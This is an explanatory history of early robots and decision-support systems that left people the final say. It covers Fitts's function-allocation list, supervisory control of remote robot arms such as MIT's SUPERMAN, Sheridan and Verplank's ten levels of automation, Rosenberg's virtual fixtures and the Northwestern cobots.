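# Early cooperative robots and decision-support systems that left people in control

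## Why did early designers leave the decision to a person?

From the 1950s to the early 2000s, engineers, doctors and management researchers built many kinds of machines that compute, propose or guide while a person decides. They included remote-controlled robot arms, robots that steer a worker's hand, programs that suggest diagnoses or help managers compare plans, and planning aids for air traffic control and space missions. These machines came from separate fields with different vocabularies, but they all left a person the final say, meaning the authority to accept, change or reject the machine's proposals before they take effect.

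A person can hold that authority in three positions, which differ in how much the person decides. An aided operator decides with every movement, for example when moving a tool by hand while a computer-generated barrier keeps it out of a forbidden area. An approver decides once per proposal, as when a doctor reads the diagnosis a program suggests and then chooses how to treat the patient. A supervisor sets the goal and can take over, but otherwise decides mostly by letting the machine continue. For example, an operator sends a distant robot arm to fetch an object, watches it work, and stops it if it goes wrong.

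*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) set out four possible roles for future air traffic controllers. In the first, machines would do everything. In the second, machines would still do everything, but people would monitor them. In the third, people would perform a few critical functions, such as planning and judgement, and leave the rest to semi-automatic machinery. In the fourth, people would stay in primary control, helped by better computers and displays. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, wrote the report with nine other psychologists. They did not choose among these roles, but designers spent decades working on their question of which jobs should go to people and which to machines.

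### The pilot as part of a circuit

The phrase "man in the loop" originally described a circuit and had little to do with authority. In control engineering, a loop compares what a device is doing with what it should be doing and uses the difference to correct it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In the 1940s, engineers began to include the gunner or pilot in their models of the loop. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, credits the first such models to Tustin in Britain in 1944 and to James, Nichols and Phillips in the United States in 1947. These models applied the kinds of equations engineers used for machines to a person controlling a tank or an aircraft.

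Psychologists took up the idea quickly. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, organised a section on controls around "man as a link in a control system", and reported that people following a moving target correct their aim about twice a second. Beals (1952), in *The human operator as a link in closed-loop control systems*, presented the same idea to electrical engineers. McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, defined a man-machine system as a closed control loop containing a machine and an operator who takes an active part.

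By 1967 the phrase was a title. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, wrote the volume "Man in the Loop" for a NASA series, and gave this formula for an operator who sees an error on a display and tries to remove it:

$$Y_p = K_p\,e^{-j\omega\tau}\,\frac{T_L\,j\omega + 1}{(T_n\,j\omega + 1)(T_I\,j\omega + 1)}$$

$Y_p$ relates the operator's response to the error at each frequency $\omega$ ($j$ is the square root of −1, which lets one expression describe both the size and the timing of the response). The gain, $K_p$, is how strongly the operator reacts. The reaction delay, $\tau$, is normally between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, and engineers usually set the lag of nerves and muscles, $T_n$, at 0.1 seconds. The operator adjusts the remaining two terms to suit the vehicle. $T_L$, up to about 2.5 seconds, represents acting on where the error is heading, and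 $T_I$, up to about 20 seconds, represents smoothing the response. Engineers put whatever the formula didn't capture into a separate term called the remnant.

Pilots make these adjustments without conscious effort. Sheridan credits McRuer and colleagues with finding that operators adapt so well that person and machine together behave much the same, even when the machine changes. But the adjustment can take 15 to 30 seconds, and Smith warned that such a delay could be catastrophic in an emergency.

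This loop included a person because early aircraft were unstable unless a pilot closed the circuit. The formula has no term for permission or refusal, and a gunner who tracked a target perfectly under orders was "in the loop" without deciding anything that mattered. Today both engineers and lawyers use "human in the loop", usually to mean that a system's action depends on a person's input or approval. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Christopher Wickens uses the phrase in an intermediate sense, for automated systems in which a person has to intervene when the automation fails.

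Smith's volume already covers both the engineering sense of the phrase and the question of authority. When a man is present, Smith wrote, he is "by convention, given command authority over the system". Command requires information and some means of interrupting the automatic functions. A pilot who may have to interrupt must follow the loop so closely that he may as well form part of it. Smith observed that, because of this authority, pilots could acquire jobs that automatic equipment would have done efficiently. One report cannot establish that the modern sense of the phrase grew out of this reasoning, but it shows that control theory had not settled who should be in charge.

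### Who does what better

If a circuit can contain either a person or a device, somebody has to choose between them. The 1951 air traffic report proposed choosing by comparing the two, and later writers called this comparison the Fitts list.

| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
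| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deduction, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Some entries in Fitts's list of human and machine abilities were based on measurements. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft after first seeing their instruments, far longer than an autopilot would take. Fitts admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion. The argument for human judgement was that an experienced controller can meet an emergency unlike any earlier one by drawing on partly similar cases, which no machine memory of the day could select. Fitts and his colleagues also qualified the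 whole list, writing that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do".

In one of the field's founding documents, Fitts argued that machines should monitor people rather than the reverse. People who sit inactive for long periods grow bored and sometimes fall asleep, and someone who must take over in an emergency needs to have been following the traffic beforehand. He therefore wanted controllers to make most of the decisions, with equipment that would make it impossible for them to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The railways had long worked this way, with staff keeping the trains moving and automatic equipment bearing the main responsibility for preventing collisions.

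In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan criticized the method of comparing people with machines. He quoted two practitioners who thought that ten years of work had brought designers no closer to a systematic way of dividing tasks. Jordan accepted every fact on the lists, but he argued that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable, so a designer who compares them item by item will end up leaving the person out. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) quotes this objection at length. Jordan considered people and machines complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible, and he thought the useful question was how to combine them.

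Fitts had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier, in 1962. He argued that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a model from which engineers could build a machine to do it as well or better. On this view, a function that only people could perform was one that psychology had not yet explained. He said he had fallen into a "trap" by making a list at all and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

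De Winter and Dodou defend the list against its author, replying that it reserved for people exactly the abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as induction. This argument is weak because the list compared people with "present-day machines", and De Winter and Dodou themselves note that machine learning has since brought inductive reasoning to computers. Their better argument is that an engineer can use the list, but not talk of partnership, to decide whether to automate a given function. Dekker and Woods (2002) took Jordan's side further. They argued that automation changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so there is no fixed stock of tasks to share out. Neither side has produced a method that settled the matter, and Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, saw little progress on dividing roles in more than sixty years.

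### Partnership and augmentation

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960), a psychologist who had turned to computing, complained that operators in some large military control systems mainly did the jobs that "it proved infeasible to automate". Such systems had been intended to be fully automatic but had fallen short. Licklider wanted a closer partnership, in which a computer would help while the person was still working out what the problem was. With the machines of the day, a battle would be over before the computer could help a commander plan it. The commander might formulate a problem, spend the next day with a programmer, and a week later get a long sheet of numbers that suggested one tactic worth exploring.

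Licklider's evidence came from his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to note what he did during the hours he regarded as work, though he cut the scheme back when he found that he was mainly keeping records. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. At one point he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech in noise, and no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures, after which he needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He was also embarrassed to find that he had been choosing what to work on largely by how much clerical labour it would need.

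Licklider acknowledged that one man's diary was an inadequate sample of technical work, but it did suggest how to divide the work between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It could also suggest courses of action, as the computers of SAGE, the American air defence system, already did. People would also handle situations for which the program had no routine. Each such situation is very unlikely, but their combined probability is often too large to neglect.

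Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last. He conceded that machines would one day do most thinking better than people. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He qualified even the human role of setting goals with the phrase "at least in the early years". In the history by Hancock and colleagues, Raja Parasuraman traces adaptive automation back to Licklider. In adaptive automation, a system shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change, so no particular task permanently belongs to the person.

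Douglas Engelbart, of the Stanford Research Institute, offered a more lasting reason to keep the person at the centre. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) aimed to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He identified four kinds of help: artifacts (physical tools, including computers), language, methods of working, and training. He expected an improvement in any one to lead to improvements in the others.

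Engelbart's example is an architect working with a computer "clerk" and a screen three feet across. The architect enters a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch concrete walls, and the clerk redraws the building on its hillside. When the architect checks for glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. To develop such a system, Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first, starting with tools for computer programmers, and use them to speed up the later research.

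In this scheme, the system is supposed to produce understanding in the architect, so a cleverer clerk does not by itself make the architect redundant. A client who only wants a sound building might disagree.

### Four reasons for keeping a person in charge

Designers had at least four reasons for leaving the decision to a person, and they often didn't distinguish between them. The simplest was that the machines were not good enough. This reason underlies most of the human side of the Fitts list, as well as Licklider's expectation of an interim in which people and computers would work together. It stops applying to each function as machines become good enough to perform it. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could list face recognition, lip-reading, chess and general-knowledge questions as activities in which computers surpassed people under some conditions, and computers have improved considerably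 since. Licklider's point about rare situations will probably remain valid the longest, since a machine can outperform people on every ordinary case and still lack a routine for an unusual one.

Someone also had to be responsible for the result. Smith's "convention" of giving command to whoever is aboard fits this reason, although he did not spell it out. A doctor is responsible for a treatment however accurate the program that suggested it, unless the law, an employer or a profession moves that responsibility elsewhere, for instance to the manufacturer. Sheridan, in a history that ends in 1985, suggested that the last human role might be deciding what is good and what is not, and added that nobody he knew thought a computer could do that. Whether or not that is still true, it is hard to separate choosing the goal from being responsible for the result.

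The danger of powerful machines also remains. If anything, it grows as machines become more capable, because they can do more harm when they are wrong or when someone gives them the wrong goal. But danger was not always a reason to leave a person in control. Smith wrote that missile control developed without a man in the loop partly because failures were catastrophic, and Fitts wanted automatic safeguards over controllers for safety. Licklider thought a military commander might have ten minutes or less for a critical decision. Danger is a good reason to have some check on a machine, but whether a person is a good check is a separate question that experiments can answer.

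Finally, many users would not have accepted a machine that made the decision for them. The theoretical papers offer little direct evidence on this, though Licklider noted that one can hardly take a general or a company president away from work to learn typing, and guessed that a president would take up a computer only as a hobby. A doctor or a manager could leave a program switched off, so a builder who wanted it used had to leave the decision with them. This reason depends more on the users than on the machine. Telephone callers had grown used to automatic exchanges by 1951, though no one had proved that the exchanges had better judgement than operators. But a professional whose standing rests on judgement may turn down a program even if it has the better record.

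## How did one operator supervise a remote robot arm?

Remote-controlled arms of the early 1960s worked over short distances, often through direct linkages, so the arm moved as soon as the operator did. If the arm were on the Moon, an operator on Earth would have to wait five or six seconds to see the result of each movement, because a signal relayed by satellite takes that long to make the round trip. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this problem for most of the decade. Their solution was supervisory control, in which the operator supervises a computer that carries out short stretches of the task.

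### Moving, stopping and waiting

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how much a delay slowed a simple task. In some circumstances, they could use measurements made without a delay to predict how long the task would take with one. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, explained that this was possible because most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy he called "move-and-wait", in which they made a movement, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one.

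Ferrell's arm could only slide in two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tried the same thing with an arm that could move and turn in every direction, as a human hand can. He created the delay by threading one videotape through two recorders about 26 inches apart, so that the second recorder played the camera's picture 3.5 seconds after the first recorded it. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate over a peg. Drapes hid the arm from them, and white noise in their earphones masked its sounds.

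All three operators made a move and then waited to see the result, although nobody had told them to. With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long. The delay affected final positioning most. Without it, operators had coped with the flat television picture by moving the object back and forth until it looked right, but they couldn't do this when they saw each movement 3.5 seconds late. They also had to hold the control arm still while they waited, and breathing alone could shift it.

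The cost of waiting is easy to estimate. If a task takes $T_0$ seconds without a delay, and the operator makes $n$ moves and waits $d$ seconds after each, the total is roughly

$$T \approx T_0 + nd$$

Suppose a task takes 5 seconds without a delay and needs 12 moves. With Black's delay of 3.5 seconds, the waits add 42 seconds, so the task takes 47 seconds. With a six-second delay to the Moon, it takes 77 seconds. The real figures would be a little higher, because Black found that each wait lasted slightly longer than the delay. An operator can save time only by making fewer moves, which is hard when the work needs precision.

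Moving and waiting works, but it is slow and depends on the object staying where it was in the last picture. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the far end that could make limited decisions under supervision from home base. The computer can read the arm's sensors and correct its movements without waiting for the operator, who then waits through the delay once per instruction instead of once per movement. If a single instruction covered all 12 moves in the example, the delay would add about 3.5 seconds rather than 42, provided nothing went wrong.

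The term "supervisory control" came from the workplace. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) described a supervisor as someone who plans subordinates' work, teaches them how to do it, monitors them, corrects them when they fall short, and otherwise trusts them to carry on. Roboticists still use the term. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) places supervisory control at one end of a range and direct control, in which the user moves the robot without any automated help, at the other.

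### The SUPERMAN system

Thurston Brooks built SUPERMAN at MIT in the late 1970s as a master's student of Thomas Sheridan, who had worked with Ferrell on the delay problem. By then the group was interested in the seabed as well as space. In 1966 the United States had lost a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Palomares, Spain. The crewed submersible Alvin found the bomb but became entangled, and an unmanned vehicle, CURV, attached the lines and raised the bomb. Within a decade more than 50 sophisticated remote vehicles were in use, and Brooks and Sheridan wanted to make the vehicles' arms more useful.

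SUPERMAN consisted of a pair of arms, a minicomputer and a console of labelled buttons. The operator moved one arm, the master, and the other, the slave, copied it. The operator could also drive the slave with a joystick or switches. The computer was always in one of five states:

- Standby. The operator controls the slave arm by hand.
- Define. The operator teaches the computer a routine, by moving the arm to each position and pressing buttons.
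- Edit. The operator changes, inserts, copies or deletes lines of a routine.
- Execute. The computer suspends manual control and runs a routine. Afterwards it returns the arm to where the operator left it and hands back control.
- Takeover. The operator has interrupted a routine and is resuming manual control.

In the Execute state, the operator could run a new routine one line at a time and limit the arm's speed. The computer monitored the force on every joint. If the arm hit something, the computer backed it away, sounded a series of beeps, and stopped until the operator told it to continue.

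This arrangement was mainly traded control, in which person and machine take turns. When collecting samples, for example, the operator steered the gripper to an object, grasped it and pressed a button. The computer then carried the object to a bucket. In shared control, both act on the same task at once, as when a person moves a tool while a program keeps it level. Brooks and Sheridan suggested a form of shared control for work that keeps moving relative to the vehicle, but they had not tested it. Virtual fixtures, the computer-generated guides of the 1990s, are also a form of shared control.

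### Taking a nut off a bolt

The nut-removal routine shows how much work the operator handed over to the computer. To teach it the routine, the operator first pressed a button marked "relative". This made the computer measure every later position from the gripper's position at the start of the routine, so one routine would work on any nut at any angle. The operator then placed the gripper on a nut, recorded the position, set the grip strength, rotated the gripper half a turn and recorded that position too. The operator entered the remaining steps with a few more buttons.

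To use the routine, the operator steered the gripper to a nut and pressed a button. The computer then went through these steps:

1. Grip the nut.
2. Turn it half a turn.
3. Pull back by 300 units, in the direction that would take the nut off the bolt.
4. Measure the force resisting the pull.
5. If the force is greater than 100 units, the nut is still on the thread. Move forward again, let go, turn the gripper back and return to step 1.
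6. Otherwise the nut is free. Stop, still holding it.

A second routine moved the arm over a bucket, dropped the nut and pulled the arm back. It used fixed positions because the bucket was always in the same place. The operator could join the two routines and assign them to one button.

The computer uses the force test to check whether the nut is off, which an operator would otherwise do by tugging at it. The test is crude, because the resistance could also exceed 100 if the gripper snagged on something, and the computer would then keep turning a nut that was already loose. The routine for attaching a bolt was more refined and could distinguish crossed threads, threads that had failed to engage, and a properly tight bolt. But Brooks had thought of each of these outcomes beforehand. Brooks and Sheridan quote Sheridan's remark that "we automate what we understand and can predict" and hope that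 the human supervisor will take care of the rest.

### Taking control back

An operator could interrupt a running routine by pressing the stop button, which halted the arm, and could then continue the routine, jump to another part of it or return to manual control. Pulling on the manual control let the operator take over immediately, without pressing a button first. A red panic button cut the power to the arm.

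The operator could easily override the computer by pulling on a joystick, because a joystick controls the arm's speed. Pilots override an autopilot in much the same way. This was harder with the master arm, which controls the slave arm's position. While the computer ran a routine, the slave moved but the master stayed still. If the computer had simply reconnected them, the slave would have lurched to match the master's position, possibly during an emergency.

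Brooks and Sheridan kept the difference between the two arms at the moment of takeover, then removed it gradually. Removing it too quickly would make the slave arm move in ways the operator hadn't asked for, while removing it too slowly would leave the operator handling the emergency with a control out of line with the arm. They ran trials along an emergency path to find a reasonable rate, and let the operator speed it up by pressing the stop button. When the difference was small, it usually vanished before the operator noticed.

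Authority to take over is therefore not enough, because the machine must also be in a condition that a person can take over. Distance further limits the supervisor's ability to intervene. If a picture takes three seconds to arrive from the Moon and a command takes three seconds to go back, an order to stop takes effect at least six seconds after the event that prompted it. With that delay, the computer's own rule about excessive force would have to handle any collision, because the supervisor would still be looking at a picture from before it happened.

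### Did supervision save time?

Brooks and Sheridan compared supervision with four kinds of manual control. Two used the master arm, one with force feedback, which lets the operator feel what the slave arm touches, and one without. Of the other two, one used a joystick and the other a set of switches. Operators worked from television pictures, with one or two camera views, and did each task five times under each condition. The six tasks imitated underwater work: fetching a tool, returning it to its rack, removing a nut, sorting 13 samples into buckets, opening or closing a valve, and digging.

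Four of the seven participants had trained for about 20 hours each, and two had only three hours of practice. The seventh was Brooks, who had designed the system and had more than 200 hours of experience with such arms. Only he did the valve and digging tasks, so those results show what an expert could do with the system.

The full design needed 1,120 runs, which the researchers reduced to 680, partly by calculating some results. They split the time for a supervised task into two parts:

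$$T = t_i + t_p$$

Here $t_i$ is the time the operator takes to bring the gripper to the work, and $t_p$ is the time the computer takes to do the rest. Because $t_p$ was nearly constant, the researchers could time an operator reaching a nut by hand and add the computer's usual time for removing it. They calculated the supervised times for the nut and the valve this way, without running those tasks under supervision.

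| Task | Supervision was faster than | Supervision was not faster than |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | Switches, joystick, master arm without force feedback | Master arm with force feedback |
| Returning a tool | Switches, joystick, master arm without force feedback | Master arm with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | Switches, joystick, master arm without force feedback | Master arm with force feedback |
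| Sorting samples | Switches, joystick | Master arm, with or without force feedback |
| Opening or closing a valve | All four with one camera view; only the more complex controls with two | The simpler controls with two camera views |
| Digging | Switches, joystick | Master arm, with or without force feedback |

Supervision helped most where manual control was awkward. Operators using switches had to think about how to move the arm from one point to another, so letting the computer do this saved a lot of time. Operators who could move the arm naturally and feel what it touched gained little or nothing. For sorting and digging, which needed no sense of touch, the master arm was faster than supervision even without force feedback. The gains were largest for fetching and returning tools, where the operator only had to press a button, and people with little training gained more than those with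 a lot.

In principle, the computer should be at least as fast as a person, since it could replay the operator's best performance. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, attributed its slower performance to the time it spent on calculation and to its rigid routines, which followed a fixed path while people adapted their movements as they went.

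Supervision also reduced errors such as collisions and dropped objects, though its advantage over the master arm with force feedback was sometimes too small to mean much. It introduced one new kind of error, in which people sorting samples occasionally pressed the wrong button and the computer delivered the sample to the wrong bucket. Supervision may also have been less tiring. Participants complained of tiredness and boredom during manual work and rested between runs, whereas the researchers realized afterwards that they had run the supervised trials back to back without anyone complaining. They had not set out to measure fatigue, so this is only a hint.

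The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments included a delay, the problem that had led to supervisory control, because the equipment for testing it wasn't ready in time. Brooks and Sheridan argued that a delay could only make manual control look worse, and Black's results make that very likely. But the comparison also left out the time needed to teach the computer each routine. That time hardly matters for a vehicle that removes hundreds of nuts, but teaching the computer a single unusual job might take longer than doing it by hand. An independent trial, *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, also found that trading control with a computer shortened tasks and that people preferred it to manual control.

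### Ten levels of automation

While Brooks was building SUPERMAN, Sheridan and another colleague, William Verplank, were developing a general way to describe such divisions of labour. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles for the US Navy. It became best known for a scale of ten levels of automation, which ranks ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer.

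| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most, carries out what the person has decided | The whole decision |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one | Following the suggestion or ignoring it |
| 4 | Selects an action | Deciding whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action, and carries it out if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
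| 6 | Selects an action, gives notice in good time, and carries it out unless the person stops it | Stopping it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if its program determines that the person should know | Reading any report that comes |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and determines whether to report | Nothing |

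At levels 3 and 4 the computer only suggests actions. At level 5 it can act, but only after a person approves. The important change comes at level 6, where the computer acts unless someone stops it, so it goes ahead even if the supervisor is distracted or asleep. From level 7 onwards the person learns of an action only afterwards, if at all, and no longer has the final say over it.

SUPERMAN is hard to place at a single level on this scale because the level depends on which decision is being rated. The operator decided that a nut should come off, chose the routine and started it, which is level 1. Once the routine was running, the computer determined whether the nut was free and what to do next without asking anyone, which is level 7 or above.

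In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scheme to deal with part of the problem. They divided the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An alarm system, for example, may gather and analyse information automatically but leave every action to a person. SUPERMAN was highly automated in carrying out actions but did little to choose among them. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to judge each combination first by its effects on people, including their workload, their awareness of what is going on and the loss of skills they no longer practise, and then by how reliable the automation was and how serious its mistakes would be.

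Some critics rejected the idea of levels. Dekker and Woods thought that even a finer scale treated the work as a fixed set of tasks and left out the new work that automation creates, such as keeping track of what the computer is doing. In SUPERMAN's Takeover state, for example, the operator has to deal with a mismatch between the master and the slave that arises only because a computer has been moving one of them.

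In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy. It argued that these levels draw attention to the machine and away from how it and its operators work together, and that a single mission can need different arrangements for different functions at the same time. This is a strong objection to labelling a whole system with one number, but a weaker one to using the scale for a particular decision, where the difference between waiting for approval and acting unless stopped is real and easy to check. Even then, the number doesn't indicate whether the person has enough time and information to use their authority.

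The levels also lead to a testable prediction that the amount of automation affects how well people cope when it fails. In 2014 Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok reported an experiment in which 36 people, acting as space mission specialists, steered a simulated robot arm to a target. The researchers varied how much the automation helped with choosing camera views and guiding the arm. The guidance failed in some runs, and a hazard-avoidance system failed in others.

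While the automation worked, more of it improved performance and reduced workload. When it failed, the people who had been given the most help did much worse. The researchers linked this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it does not report, and they favoured an intermediate amount of help. This result may support SUPERMAN's way of trading control. To remove a nut, its operator had to guide the gripper to it by hand, and so had looked closely at the work just before the computer took over.

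## How can a robot guide a person's hands without taking over?

In supervisory control, a computer performs whole stretches of a task. But some work, such as cutting bone or easing a dashboard into a car, needs a person's touch throughout. For such work, engineers in the 1990s developed forms of shared control in which a person moves the tool or load and the machine limits where it can go.

Louis Rosenberg, a Stanford graduate student working at a US Air Force laboratory, compared this kind of help to a ruler. Someone drawing a line freehand has to watch the pencil constantly, and the line still wobbles. With a ruler, they can draw a straighter line faster and look at other things while doing it. When they are cutting, the ruler's edge can also protect the work if the knife slips. In *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, Rosenberg (1992) proposed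 giving the operators of remote robots similar computer-generated guides, which he called virtual fixtures. The operator can feel, hear or see a virtual fixture, but it does not physically exist where the robot is working.

A virtual fixture can therefore occupy the same space as a solid object. Rosenberg imagined a surgeon operating through a remote robot and seeing what looks like a sheet of glass passing through the patient's body. The sheet would stop the scalpel from cutting too deep, and a groove in it would guide the incision. The surgeon could add or remove the sheet by pressing a button, and it would not need to be sterilized.

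Most researchers in this field wanted a link so transparent that operators would feel present at the remote site. Rosenberg described his work as "corrupting the transparency", because he added sensations that did not come from the site. He hoped these would help operators do better than they could with their own hands.

### Eight fixtures and a peg

Rosenberg tested eight fixtures, five with eight people and three with six. Each person wore an exoskeleton, a frame that measured their upper-body movements. A robot arm across the laboratory copied the movements of their right hand. They looked through magnifying lenses at a distant screen, which made the robot's peg appear where their own hand seemed to be. They had to pull the peg out of one hole and push it into another, 4 or 16 centimetres away, as fast as possible.

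The exoskeleton could not transmit forces from the robot, so the wearer could not feel the peg touch the board. The wearer could feel the fixtures, because Rosenberg made them from real acrylic sheets mounted on a table, out of view. He wanted crisp surfaces, which the force-feedback devices of the time might not have produced. Only the sounds that accompanied two of the fixtures came from a computer. The experiment therefore tested whether such guides help people, but did not test how well a computer could imitate them.

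To compare easy and hard versions of the task, Rosenberg used a measure that Paul Fitts had introduced in 1954, three years after his list of human and machine abilities. Fitts treated a movement as a quantity of information, which grows with the distance and shrinks with the room for error:

$$ID = \log_2\frac{2A}{W} \qquad\qquad I_p = \frac{ID}{t}$$

$ID$ is the difficulty of the movement in bits, $A$ is the distance, and $W$ is the difference between the diameters of the hole and the peg. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken, $t$, gives the index of performance, $I_p$, in bits per second. In the hardest version, people moved a peg 16 centimetres and put it into a hole half a centimetre wider than the peg. Here $2A/W$ is 64, so the difficulty is 6 bits. Without a fixture, this took 2.16 seconds on average, so the index of performance was about 2.8 bits per second.

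| Fixture | Reduction in average time | Gain in bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Plate for the idle left hand to rest on | 15% | 20% |
| Horizontal surface, like a table top | 17% | 21% |
| Table top and a wall that limits how far back the hand can go | 24% | 34% |
| Table top and a slanting wall that funnels the hand towards the hole | 35% | 59% |
| The same, with a stop in front of the hole | 32% | 53% |
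| The same funnel, with a second funnel into the hole | 34% | 57% |
| Table top and tones that rise in pitch across the board | 34% | 52% |
| Both funnels and a tone just before the hole | 41% | 70% |

The best-known result, a performance gain of up to 70%, was measured in bits per second. The time savings in the table come from Rosenberg's average times. He reported larger savings, such as 53% for the best fixture, because he divided each saving by the average of the times with and without the fixture. Dividing by the time without the fixture, as people normally do, gives 41%.

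Even that saving may be partly due to practice. Groups of six people working without a fixture averaged 1.54 seconds in one set of results and 1.27 seconds in another. The best fixture cut the average to 0.92 seconds, 41% less than the first figure but only 28% less than the second. Rosenberg repeated the table-top fixture in most sessions to track learning, but he did not vary the order of the fixtures from person to person until his next study.

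Even the two fixtures that helped least improved performance. One was a table top that stopped the hand from moving up or down. The robot already ignored vertical movement, and the participants knew this, but even after 144 practice trials they were apparently still spending effort on controlling it. The other was a plate for the left hand, which could not guide the right hand. Rosenberg had noticed that people who did the task without the robot rested their free hand on the board. The plate let the operators do the same, and their improvement suggests that a fixture helps partly by giving people a sense of where they are.

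The second funnel, which guided the peg the last short distance into the hole, made no measurable difference, probably because the larger movement across the board took most of the time. Adding tones to the table top made people 18% faster than the table top alone, though most of them did not realize they had sped up.

### Fixtures and delay

A virtual fixture is generated at the operator's end, so the operator feels it immediately even when the picture from the remote site arrives late. Rosenberg (1993), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance*, repeated the peg task with delays of 250 and 450 milliseconds. Without a fixture, the delays increased the average time by 36% and 44%. With both funnels, the increases were 4% and 2%, small enough to be due to chance.

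Participants said that without a fixture they resorted to the move-and-wait strategy that Ferrell had observed. With the funnels, they could feel when the peg was in position and did not have to wait. The plate for the left hand was little help here. At the longer delay, people using it slowed down by 43%, almost as much as people with no fixture.

Rosenberg argued that fixtures were especially suitable for unfamiliar places because, unlike predictive displays, which show the operator a simulation of what the robot is about to do, they do not require a detailed model of the remote site. But a fixture such as a funnel helps only if someone has placed it in front of the right hole, and in his tests Rosenberg knew exactly where the hole was. He suggested a workstation where operators could build their own fixtures from simple parts for new tasks, though they would still need to know where the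 danger or target lay. The delays in his tests were also much shorter than those of a link to the Moon.

### A robot without a drive motor

Rosenberg's operators worked at a distance from the object. In a car factory, the worker is right next to the machine and the load, so a machine strong enough to guide the load may also be strong enough to hurt the worker.

By the mid-1990s robots welded and painted car bodies, but people did most of the final assembly. In *Cobots*, Akella, Peshkin and Colgate (1997) explained that fitting a door or an instrument panel depends on touch and sight, and that robots could not yet do it reliably. Prasad Akella, an engineer at General Motors, estimated in IndustryWeek's *Here Come the Cobots!* that a typical plant might have 300 robots for welding, 50 or 100 for painting, and perhaps one in general assembly.

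In 1995 the General Motors Foundation gave a grant to Michael Peshkin and J. Edward Colgate, mechanical engineers at Northwestern University. They went to a pickup truck plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, where workers guided dashboards and heating units into cabs on a moving line. The parts were bulky, the angles were awkward, and the workers had back pain. The workers welcomed the idea of physical help, although Peshkin recalls in Northwestern Engineering's *20 Years Later* that he had expected them to shun the engineers for trying to automate more jobs. The two engineers also tried some of the jobs themselves.

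During a church service, Colgate thought of the solution, a wheel that a computer steers but does not drive. The inventors first called their device a "programmable constraint machine", then offered $50 to anyone in the laboratory who could think of a friendlier name. Brent Gillespie, a postdoctoral researcher, won with "cobot", from "collaborative robot".

Peshkin and Colgate (1996), in *"Cobots" work with people*, described the simplest version, the unicycle, which has a single wheel below a handle. A frame of rails keeps it upright. A sensor in the handle measures how hard and in which direction the user pushes, and another measures how fast the wheel rolls. The only motor steers the wheel. The steering axis passes through the spot where the wheel touches the floor, so steering does not move the handle. The inventors wrote that "no amount of malevolent steering" by the computer could make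 the cobot move on its own.

A wheel rolls easily in the direction it points but strongly resists sliding sideways. The computer uses this property in two ways:

- In free mode, the user can go anywhere. If the user pushes sideways, the computer turns the wheel until the sideways force disappears. The cobot then behaves like furniture on casters, although it has no caster.
- In virtual-wall mode, the handle has reached a boundary that exists only in the software. The computer turns the wheel parallel to the boundary and keeps it there. The user can slide along the wall but cannot push through it. As soon as the user pushes away from the wall, free mode resumes.

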